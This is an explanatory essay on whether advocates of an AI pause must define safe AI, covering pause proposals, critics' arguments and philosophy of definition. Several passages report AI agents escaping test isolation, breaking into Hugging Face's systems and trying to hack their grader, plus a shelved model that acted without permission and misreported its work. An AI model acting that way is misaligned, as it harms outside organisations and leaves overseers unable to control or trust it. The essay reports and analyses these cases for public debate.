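# Must advocates of an AI pause be able to say what safe AI would look like?

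## What a pause would stop, and who has asked for one

An AI pause is a temporary halt to the training of AI systems more capable than today's. A pause imposed by law or treaty is usually called a moratorium. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter urged every AI laboratory to stop training its largest systems for at least six months. Some later proposals are far stricter and others much weaker, and in 2026 the heads of leading laboratories also called for slower development. Advocates of a pause are repeatedly asked what would show that it is safe to resume. An answer to that question is an exit condition, which states what must be true before the pause ends and who decides whether it is true. Critics argue that there is no case for a pause without one.

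### Training and alignment

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its core is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is noise at first. During pretraining, the longest stage of training, software feeds the network passages of text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The software repeats this over trillions of words, on many thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. Predicting the text of a chemistry textbook or a chess commentary well requires a fair amount of knowledge of chemistry or chess, which is roughly why pretraining produces such general ability.

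Developers then train the network using grades. People or other models rate its answers, or software checks whether its code runs, and a similar adjustment makes highly graded behaviour more likely. This turns a predictor of text into an agent, a system that can work through a long task with a browser and a command line.

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, even in situations its training did not cover. (The Indian Express defines alignment more demandingly, as making sure that a system does what is best for humans.) The difficulty lies in the new situations. Developers write the training procedure and the grading scheme but not the weights, and the weights contain no line they could look up to see what the model will do when it comes across an unlocked server. Researchers can trace some mechanisms inside a network, but not yet enough to predict its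 behavior in general.

Good grades also do not show whether a model is disposed to solve the task or to get a high score by any available route, because both kinds of model earn the same grades until a shortcut turns up. Developers can test for shortcuts, but a test covers only the situations they thought to set up.

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored them. He adds that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

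### From the 2023 letter to the laboratories' own appeals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It described a race to build digital minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By early May the institute listed 27,565.

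The letter's condition for building powerful AI systems matters more than the six months. The signatories wrote that developers should build such systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that the risks "will be manageable". They added that this confidence should be well justified and increase with the size of a system's potential effects. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote supports that phrase by citing the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which require that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". That is a different standard, closer to what regulators require of a car than to the proof beyond reasonable doubt that courts require for a conviction.

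The proposal was narrower than much of the reaction to it suggested. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to stop AI research in general or the use of products already on the market. It suggested setting the limit by the amount of computation used in a training run, which it said most researchers considered a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model is. It also conceded that the work it had in mind "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

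Neither Amodei nor Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the letter. Some of the objections came from people with no stake in the AI race. The Indian Express reports that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who work on AI ethics, criticized the letter for focusing on hypothetical future threats when people were already misusing AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI for more than two decades, refused to sign for the opposite reason. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), published in *TIME* that same month, he granted that six months would be better than nothing but called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system and to lower the cap over the years, since better algorithms would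 otherwise allow more capable systems to be trained within the same limit. He was willing to see states enforce these limits by airstrike on a rogue data centre.

The field took more than sixty years to get from the first notion of AI to the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky argued that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. By "safe" he meant only that it does not kill literally everyone. Engineers ordinarily learn from failures, but he argued that a failure of this kind would leave nobody to learn from it, so the first attempt has to work. If his premises hold, a six-month pause is far too short.

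In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter text than its 2023 letter. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every cognitive task, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who laid the groundwork for modern neural networks, were early signatories, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). The Center for AI Safety later put the total at over 50,000. The 2023 letter would have stopped the next model more powerful than GPT-4, whereas the 2025 prohibition would let a laboratory keep training models that fell short of superintelligence, so somebody would have to define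 where superintelligence begins.

In 2026, appeals began to come from inside the companies. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei signed too, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The signatories worried that AI systems would soon automate AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Amodei calls this process, in which models help build successively better models, recursive self-improvement.

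The employees made a modest request. They wanted the United States to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, because industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". Their request leaves open whether anyone should use those tools to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The signatories also explained that their employers would not simply slow down, because each company and each country is under intense pressure not to do so alone.

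Amodei went further in an essay of September 2026. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, citing early recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, that laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states, so far as they can verify it. For him, pacing means taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with third parties confirming that the developer has done so, and "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

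He also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because he did not see what anyone would do with the extra time. Models of that generation could hardly act or deceive, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that current models are worth studying, so an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The time may not have been wasted in 2023, since rules and institutions also take years to build, but it is fair to ask of any pause how the extra time would be used.

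Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* sensibly does not treat Musk's post as a full endorsement of the plan. Governments were less receptive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to curb China's AI.

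In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asked him whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant party. This is a good question, because such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, and his opposition would then have to rest on the other two reasons.

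Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiation failed and China seemed set on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. He wrote that the overall aim is to prevent existentially dangerous AI "until we know with high confidence how to build those AIs safely".

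### Four different proposals

In public debate, people treat these as the same demand and call them all a "pause", but the demands differ in what would end each one.

| Proposal | What it restricts | What ends it | Who has asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause | Training runs above a set size | A date | Future of Life Institute, 2023 |
| Pause until a condition is met | Dangerous AI, or the research that leads to it | A finding that the condition holds | *Statement on Superintelligence*; Lifland |
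| Slower development | The rate of progress, while training goes on | No single event; limits tighten or loosen over time | Amodei |
| Permanent ban | Building the system at all | Nothing | None of the people quoted above |

Yudkowsky's proposal is hard to classify. His moratorium is "indefinite" only in that it has no end date, though readers often take it for a permanent ban. He estimates that solving the safety problem would take thirty years or more, which implies that someone might one day solve it. His proposal is closest to a pause until a condition is met, but he barely specifies the condition and gives no test by which anyone could recognise a solution.

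Critics who demand an exit condition are therefore asking different advocates for quite different things. A fixed-term pause ends on a set date, so its advocates don't have to define "safe", but they still have to explain what the time is for and why six months would be enough, which is Amodei's old question. The 2023 letter was still open to the harder demand, to define "safe", because it called for a pause of "at least" six months and made confidence about effects and risks the standard for building powerful systems. After six months, somebody would have had to decide whether that confidence existed.

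The demand to say what safe AI would look like applies in full to a pause that lasts until a condition is met. If nobody can say what would satisfy the condition, or who decides, the pause works like a permanent ban, whatever its advocates intended. Lifland's wording leaves open how high "high confidence" is and who "we" are.

Slower development only partly avoids the problem. The Indian Express reports that Amodei envisages checkpoints that a model passes only with certificates of alignment to match its capabilities. Each checkpoint is a small exit condition, so the evaluator needs to know what would justify signing the certificate. Lifland doubts that evaluators can avoid contested judgement calls here, given the current state of risk assessment science.

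A fixed waiting period does not require anyone to define safety. Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But such waits may gain very little time. Lifland's group estimates, with wide uncertainty, that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the 14-day version by about two weeks. The group's model also suggests that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues, as Anthropic recently did, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates this. Halting training would therefore delay AI much less than halting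 research, so a proposal for a pause should specify which it would halt.

People who want a permanent ban don't need to name a condition for lifting it, but they have the harder task of giving a reason to think that no future evidence could make the system worth building. They also have to weigh the danger against every benefit the ban would forgo, including the cures for major diseases that Amodei expects.

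The demand to say what "safe" means therefore applies to more than the people who want to stop. It applies as much to an evaluator at one of Amodei's checkpoints as to a signatory of the 2025 Statement. It is much less clear how much they must say about "safe" before a pause is justified. They might need to give a number, a test that a named body can apply, or perhaps only a list of what is wrong with today's systems.

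## The objection and its three forms

The demand for an exit condition dates from the 2023 letter. Shortly after the letter appeared, Scott Aaronson asked its signers four questions in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023). Aaronson, a computer scientist, was spending that year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, though he wrote only for himself. He thought extreme caution about AI was far from absurd, and he wrote that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to persuade him to support a pause.

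He asked whether the signatories' reasoning would also have stopped the printing press, radio, aeroplanes and the internet, and why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years. He asked when they would ever know that it was safe to resume, or at least that pausing had become riskier than continuing. He also asked why the precautionary principle (the idea that a possible grave harm justifies restraint before it is proven) would not apply forever. And he asked those who had mocked GPT as unimpressive until the week before how they could now call it an existential danger.

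A colleague did give Aaronson a reason for the six months. Each new model had made the colleague's papers on the previous one obsolete, and Aaronson remarked that six months was just enough time to get a paper into a conference.

His question about resuming is easier for the signatories to answer than it first seems. Judging that it is safe to resume requires knowing what safe AI is. But someone can judge that pausing has become riskier than continuing just by comparing the two dangers, even if they consider both unacceptable.

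Aaronson thought that one group could answer all four questions, those he called "Orthodox" Yudkowskyans, after Eliezer Yudkowsky. On his account, they would reply that AI could become to us what we are to orangutans, that six months is far too short but better than nothing, and that GPT-4 is terrifying because it is so impressive. They would know it was safe to resume when, and only when, they understood their AIs deeply enough to explain mathematically why those AIs would do nothing bad. This makes such an explanation both sufficient and necessary for a system to count as safe. Yudkowsky's own article in *TIME* contained no such test. Aaronson found the position consistent but did not share it, because he saw too many gaps in the story of how the next training run leads to everybody's death.

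Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's summary of a later debate about pausing AI, records some agreement on what a pause would restrict and how governments could enforce it by monitoring advanced chips. When to lift the pause was still one of the main disagreements.

### Anthropic's concession

Anthropic, a leading AI company, granted the critics' point in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark present evidence that AI systems do a growing share of AI development, and they argue that the world should have the option to slow or pause. They write that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but they don't specify any of these themselves.

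They come closest to an answer on what should trigger a pause. They describe one future in which progress stalls, another in which AI does most of the research while humans choose its direction, and a third in which AI systems build their own successors. They think the world is probably heading for the second, but they do not say when on the way there a pause should begin. They say a pause should let alignment research and social institutions keep up, but not how far either would have to get before the pause could be lifted. They also discuss how to verify that rival laboratories have really stopped, but this would not show whether it was safe to start again.

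Favaro and Clark also admit that if AI systems come to build their successors, the misalignment now seen occasionally in models might shrink or compound, and people may not manage to build the tools to tell which is happening. An exit condition that mentioned alignment could then be impossible to check, even after everyone had agreed on its wording.

Later that month, Jungpil Hahn, who teaches information systems at the National University of Singapore, took up the omission in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* (2026). Because he thought the company's call deserved to be taken seriously, he asked, "a pause toward what, exactly?" He wanted to know what alignment research would have to achieve before work could resume, how well people would have to understand how these systems work internally, and which institutions would have to exist,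 "verified by whom". Without such criteria, he argued, a pause is "merely a deferral".

Hahn somewhat overstates what Anthropic asked for. Favaro and Clark wanted the option of a pause, and expected their company to join one if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. People who ask for an option can reasonably leave some of its terms for later, and the company promised to convene discussions of the open questions and publish the results. But Scientific American, like Hahn, found the proposal short on specifics, and Amodei's essay in September drew similar criticism. The Tribune's opinion piece *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* (2026) said his proposals lacked detail, and asked who would select the outside evaluators and whether a body controlled by the industry should make decisions that affect all of humanity.

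Many critics object instead that nobody could enforce a pause. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, argues that rival states would not trust each other enough to stop, or to let foreigners inspect their most advanced hardware and software. It thinks the hard part is getting these states to commit to what needs to be done, rather than working out what that is. Hahn raises the enforcement problem too, but it is separate from the question of when a pause should end. A perfect exit condition would not make China or the United States comply with a treaty, and even if both complied, it could still be unclear when to end it.

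### "Safe enough" without a number

In November 2026 a safety engineer asked for something more exact than Hahn had. According to HeadTopics' *AI開発一時停止への懐疑論* (roughly, "Scepticism about an AI pause", 2026), the engineer complained that people in the debate leave "safe enough" vague. Safety assessors have to consider how many people might die, and the engineer saw no such figure in the debate and too little data to support one.

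HeadTopics does not name the engineer and seems to merge the views of several experts. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who used to work on safety at OpenAI, makes a similar point. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* (2026), drawing on a panel of experts in *WIRED*, reports her view that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, whereas concrete technical dangers call for rigorous evaluation. The podcast *Computer Says Kill* introduces her as an expert in designing critical systems such as power grids and nuclear plants, where engineers have long had to state how much risk they will accept.

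The engineer wants a figure such as a risk threshold, the highest probability of a given harm that people will accept. A made-up example is a one-in-a-million chance per year that a system kills more than a hundred people. HeadTopics traces part of this way of thinking to the Manhattan Project and describes the choice of threshold as democratic, since a society has to decide how safe is safe enough. An engineer can estimate the probability of an accident but can't determine by measurement what probability the public ought to tolerate.

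The complaint applies to AI companies at least as much as to campaigners. A developer who releases a model has judged it safe enough, and the engineer could ask that developer for the same number. HeadTopics also reports the charge that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons are inconsistent, because they use the comparison to show how dangerous AI is but then hold that the established methods of nuclear risk assessment are inadequate for AI. If those methods are inadequate, these people should explain how they measured the danger.

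### The knowledge argument

A request for an exit condition can express several different arguments, and critics seldom say which they have in mind. One is about what advocates of a pause can claim to know. Clearer Thinking (2024), a podcast, introduced an interview with Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, by asking what it might mean for an AI system to be "provably" safe and whether today's systems are provably unsafe. A sceptic will reply that nobody can call a system provably unsafe before explaining what "provably safe" means. In full, the argument would run as follows:

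1. A person who cannot say what "safe" means for an AI system cannot know that the system is unsafe.
2. Advocates of a pause cannot say what "safe" means for the systems they want to stop.
3. So they do not know that those systems are unsafe.
4. A pause is justified only if its advocates know that the systems it would stop are unsafe.
5. So the pause is not justified.

Many advocates would admit that they cannot define "safe" for a system nobody has yet built. They might reply that a pause needs only good reason to suspect danger, but a critic can replace "know" with "have good reason to believe" throughout without changing the argument's form. The argument therefore depends mainly on its opening premise, that nobody can recognise an unsafe system without being able to say what a safe one would be.

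That premise can be more or less demanding, depending on what counts as being able to say what safe AI would look like. The safety engineer would want a number, and Hahn would want a list of achievements in research and institution-building. A more lenient critic might settle for a rough description that an advocate could give today, such as a system that does not break into computers it wasn't told to access. Critics who use the argument should say which of these they require, because the stricter the requirement, the less plausible it is that people must meet it before they can know that something is dangerous.

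### The testability argument

Other critics doubt that any evidence would change the minds of people who warn about AI. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher and co-founder of the company Adaption, asked why the debate centres on one future event when it ought to be "anchored to the evidence", according to NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* (2026). She said Altman had thought GPT-2, an early predecessor of GPT-4, too dangerous to release, yet it now seems quaint. The Internet Governance Project observes that humans are still around three years after the 2023 letter. It adds that most of those who predicted extinction have retreated to predicting the end of all jobs, while American unemployment stays low. The term "p(doom)" refers to a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) urges readers to examine the assumptions and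 mathematics behind such seemingly precise claims.

None of these critics claims outright that nobody could ever test the warnings. But if GPT-2 did no great harm and the warnings continued, and if three years passed and the warnings continued, it is natural to ask what would make them stop. The 2023 letter gave no date by which the danger had to show itself, so its signatories can fairly say that nothing has refuted them, and a critic can fairly answer that this is the trouble. Set out as premises, the argument is:

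1. A warning deserves no belief if no possible observation would lead the people who give it to withdraw it.
2. If some observation would lead advocates of a pause to withdraw their warning about AI, they would be able to name it, and it would serve as an exit condition.
3. They are unable to name an exit condition.
4. So no observation would lead them to withdraw the warning, and it deserves no belief.
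5. A pause that rests on a warning of that kind is not justified.

Tests of a model's behaviour give the argument some force. Advocates of a pause count misbehaviour in a test as evidence of danger, but when a model behaves well, they can reply that it may have recognised the test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Each response may be reasonable, but if advocates give both, it is unclear which result would count in the model's favour.

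Critics will have little trouble with their first premise, because few people would openly defend a warning that no evidence could count against. Their argument depends mainly on the premise that links withdrawing a warning to naming an exit condition. To defend it, a critic has to show that people who cannot describe the decisive evidence in advance would also fail to respond to it when it arrived, and that evidence against the warning would be the sort somebody could use to end a pause.

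### The practical argument

Someone convinced that AI is dangerous can still worry about how a pause would work in practice. In a comment under Aaronson's post, Henry Kautz called it wishful thinking to suppose that a government moratorium would end after six months or cover only language models. He predicted that the United States and Europe would cut funding for AI research for years while China kept going.

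Another commenter, Alexis Hunt, described how this might happen. A government that sets too short a deadline will miss it and have to extend the pause, and little will then prevent further extensions. Hunt thought there was a case for a pause of about eighteen months, with the exit condition being a regulatory framework that deals with the dangers people can already identify. But Hunt doubted that the American government as it stood could produce such a framework, so even this modest condition might never be met in the United States.

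The argument can be stated like this:

1. How long a pause lasts depends on people in authority, who can extend it even if it began with an end date.
2. Without an exit condition, those people can always justify waiting longer, and anyone who ends the pause risks the blame for whatever goes wrong afterwards.
3. So they will keep extending a pause that has no exit condition.
4. A pause that the authorities keep extending is a permanent ban in all but name.
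5. So whoever asks for a pause without an exit condition is in effect asking for a permanent ban, and ought to defend one.

This form of the objection depends entirely on the prediction that the authorities will keep extending the pause. That prediction is about how governments and companies behave, so the history of other pauses is relevant to it, though not to the meaning of "safe".

People who take the dangers of AI seriously disagree about this prediction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) reports that people around her fear a halt in AI development might last for an extremely long time. She considers the risk low, and compares them to a man on fire who doesn't want to be put out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

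Other sceptics expect a pause to fail by ending too early. HeadTopics reports that safety specialists inside the large AI companies think commercial pressure would soon end any pause. Hahn's word "deferral" suggests something similar, a pause that ends with alignment as unsolved as before. The lack of an exit condition could plausibly make a pause either permanent or too short, but a critic cannot consistently predict both for the same pause.

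### Why one answer is not enough

Answering one of these arguments does not answer the others. Suppose an advocate shows that people can know a system is unsafe without defining "safe", perhaps by pointing to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. She has answered the knowledge argument for those agents, but she has not said what would lead her to withdraw her warning about their successors or when the authorities should let training resume.

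Or suppose she names an observation that would change her mind, such as twenty years in which superintelligent systems ran much of the economy and never acted against their instructions. That would be a good test of her warning, but nobody can run it during a pause, because the pause forbids building the systems. The authorities therefore still have no usable condition for lifting the pause. She also hasn't said what makes a system safe, only what would persuade her that it was.

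A pause that expired on a fixed date, under a law that made renewal nearly impossible, would answer the practical argument but not the other two. When the pause ended, its advocates might still be unable to define "safe" or say what would prove them wrong.

According to Aaronson, Yudkowsky's camp requires a mathematical explanation. This requirement defines "safe", specifies a finding that would lead the camp to withdraw its warning, and gives the authorities a condition for lifting the pause, so it seems to meet all three arguments. But if nobody can ever produce such an explanation, the pause will never end, and its advocates will have to defend a permanent ban.

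## Can a system be judged unsafe without a definition of safe?

The first premise of the knowledge argument is that a person who cannot say what "safe" means for an AI system cannot know that the system is unsafe. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates often seems to reason this way. He asks people who feel sure that some act is pious or brave to define piety or courage, and when they can't, he takes this as a sign that they did not know what they claimed to know. In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach called this reasoning a mistake and named it the Socratic fallacy.

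### The Socratic fallacy

Geach attributed two propositions to Plato's Socrates, which Wolfsdorf quotes in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* (2004). The first is that if you know you are applying a term correctly, you must be able to give a general criterion for applying it. The second is that it is no use trying to work out what a term means from examples. Burnyeat explains in *Examples in epistemology* that anyone who accepts the first proposition must also accept the second, because without the criterion they can't be sure that their examples are genuine. They are then left with no examples from which to reach a definition.

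Geach thought the demand for a criterion was wrong. People know "heaps of things without being able to define the terms" they use. A child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to define either well. In one of Geach's examples, somebody says that machines are not even alive, still less able to think, and an opponent challenges him to define "alive". Geach counted this challenge as a clear case of the fallacy. He could have said the same of a critic who hears that an AI system broke into another company's computers and asks for a definition of "safe".

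Scholars disagree about whether Socrates held the view. He does use examples in the *Laches*, where he grants that soldiers who hold their rank are brave and asks what they share with brave people elsewhere. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith infer that Socrates required a definition only from someone who wants to judge cases in general, as an expert does, and that other people can know a few instances without one. Wolfsdorf rejects this reading. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates reproaches himself for calling parts of speeches beautiful when he can't say what beauty is, which would make little sense if he thought he knew the clear cases without a definition.

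Whichever reading of Plato is correct, Brickhouse and Smith's version is far more plausible than the one Geach attacked, and it fits the pause debate well. An evaluator who must pass or fail every new model needs something close to a general standard, but someone can point to one flagrant failure without having one.

William Prior defends the stronger version. In *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (1998), he argues that what Geach called a fallacy is not one, because Plato used "know" in a very demanding sense, in which a person who knows something can also explain it. Without a general account of courage, nobody can know in this sense that an act is brave, but people can still hold true beliefs about brave acts and use those acts as examples. Burnyeat similarly finds that Socrates allows examples but treats them as tentative, open to revision along with the definition.

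Prior's defence could support the opening premise of the knowledge argument, but it would make another premise absurd, namely that a pause is justified only if its advocates know that the systems are unsafe. In Plato's sense of "know", advocates of a pause don't know that any AI system is unsafe. But people reasonably act on much less than that kind of knowledge, and most people who avoid a rotten plank don't know in Plato's sense that it is unsafe. In the everyday sense of "know", the second premise is easier to accept, but then Geach's reply to the opening premise works. The critic needs a single sense of "know" that makes both premises plausible, and it is hard to find one.

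Wolfsdorf raises a more serious difficulty for Geach's side. He thinks Socrates wanted definitions in ethics because people have no agreed way to settle ethical disputes, whereas they can settle a dispute about numbers by arithmetic and one about weight by weighing, as Socrates remarks in the *Euthyphro*. Judgements about safety include both kinds of question. Investigators can check the records to see whether a model entered a computer that had nothing to do with its task. They can't use records to settle whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is acceptable, so it is much more reasonable to demand a stated standard for that question.

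### Starting from cases or from a rule

Geach's puzzle resembles an ancient one, the problem of the criterion, which the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived. It begins with two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know it? Each seems to need the other answered first. *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on Chisholm's "The Problem of the Criterion"* illustrates this with Descartes's image of a barrel of apples. To sort the good apples from the bad, you seem to need a test for rot. But to check the test, you need some apples you already know are rotten.

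According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm saw only three possible responses to the problem. A particularist starts from clear cases and derives a rule from them, a methodist starts from a rule and sorts cases by it, and a sceptic says that nobody can start either way. Chisholm was a particularist. He objected that a rule adopted before looking at any cases would be arbitrary, and that the rule he considered in detail would force people to give up much of what they plainly know. But he admitted that particularists, like methodists and sceptics, assume what they need to prove. Robert Amico complained that Chisholm gave no independent reason for preferring particularism.

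In Chisholm's terms, the safety engineer who wants a figure for acceptable deaths is a methodist, who starts from a criterion, and the advocate who points to the break-in at Hugging Face is a particularist, who starts from cases. Neither can refute the other without assuming their own starting point. In practice they may be closer than this suggests, because if the agents that attacked Hugging Face met the engineer's safety threshold, the engineer would presumably doubt the threshold.

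The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust both their general rules and their judgements about cases until the two fit together as well as possible. This seems the most sensible way to work towards a standard for AI. It lets people condemn clear failures before the standard is finished, though it requires them to broadly agree on some cases.

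### The cracked girder

Suppose an inspector finds a deep crack in a girder whose load no other part of the bridge could carry. She closes the bridge, and nobody asks her to define a safe bridge first. She knows that a safe bridge must at least hold up its traffic, and that this one may not.

Supporting the weight of its traffic is a necessary condition for a bridge to be safe. A bridge that fails this condition is unsafe, but one that meets it may still be unsafe for another reason, such as a missing parapet. Meeting a sufficient condition would establish that the bridge is safe.

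Showing that something is unsafe is usually easier than showing that it is safe. A bridge is safe only if it can withstand all the loads and storms it can be expected to meet, so one ordinary lorry that would bring it down is enough to show that it is unsafe. The same is true of an AI agent, which may face far more varied situations than a bridge does.

A critic can fairly reply that a person with no idea of safety could not recognise danger. The inspector must know something about safety to see that the crack matters, because some bridges have spare girders and closing those for every crack would often be a mistake. But this supports only the most lenient version of the knowledge argument's opening premise, that advocates must be able to describe roughly some things a safe system must do, and they can do that.

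Being able to recognize an unsafe system without defining safety helps advocates less when deciding whether to lift a pause. Repairing a bridge's damaged girder removes one reason for closing the bridge but doesn't show that the rest of it is sound. Similarly, authorities can use a list of failures to identify some of what has to change before AI training resumes, but not to establish that enough has changed.

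### Two verdicts from 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that during a test of hacking skills, its models had got around the controls meant to isolate them, communicated through unauthorised channels and entered other organisations' systems. It called these actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and the whole incident a "warning shot". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims in a heading that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident as "unsafe".

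The agents failed the condition that an agent under test must stay within the test's limits and leave other people's computers alone. Nobody needed a theory of safety to apply it. Even one of the agents described the attack on an outside company as "arguably unauthorized" in written reasoning that OpenAI quotes, but the agents carried on. Most had already got the answers by cheating, and kept going because they had read that the test also checked how a solver found the answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the further intrusion didn't raise their scores.

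METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's own report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. Some of the behaviour had begun in May, before the period the analysis covered.

The verdict also has a limited scope. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it was running with fewer safeguards than the company's products have. The incident shows that the model was unsafe in that setting, but not that it would have been unsafe whatever safeguards were in place.

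In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). In internal tests it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, or tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

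Jain's "bar" concerns particular kinds of behaviour, so it is narrower than a definition of "safe", although a critic might call it one under another name. Falling short of it was enough to stop the release, and OpenAI did not have to decide whether a model that cleared it would be safe in every other respect. Jain also said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, so the bar presumably reflects a judgement about how much misbehaviour users should put up with, and another company could set it elsewhere. An outsider can accept that the model failed and still want to know how far below the bar "didn't quite" means.

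OpenAI had already found a way to measure whether a model stays within scope. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, it built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is a big improvement, and staying within scope is necessary for a safe agent. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the newer model was also harder to monitor through its written reasoning. Such monitoring helps people check whether a model meets the other conditions for safety.

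A developer can shelve a model because it fails a single condition, but releasing one implies that somebody has judged it safe enough. OpenAI made that judgement when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The demand to define "safe enough" applies much more strongly to that release than to the decision to shelve GPT-6.1.

### Systems that nobody has built

The critic's best reply accepts all of this but points out that OpenAI reached both verdicts by examining existing models, whereas a pause would stop models that don't exist yet. Geach himself warned that a discussion is futile if the parties agree neither on clear examples of a term nor on a criterion for applying it, and the critic can say that this is true of discussions about superintelligence. A failure in an existing model is also a reason to fix that model. OpenAI responded to the attack with better isolation, more monitoring, further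 alignment training and a temporary halt to some training, and its next flagship model scored 0% on the new test.

Advocates can answer by extrapolating from present failures. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes this argument on the grounds that current systems can break out of their safety confines and more capable ones are in development. Similarly, an engineer who finds cracks in one bridge has good reason to worry about a planned bridge of the same design that will carry heavier traffic.

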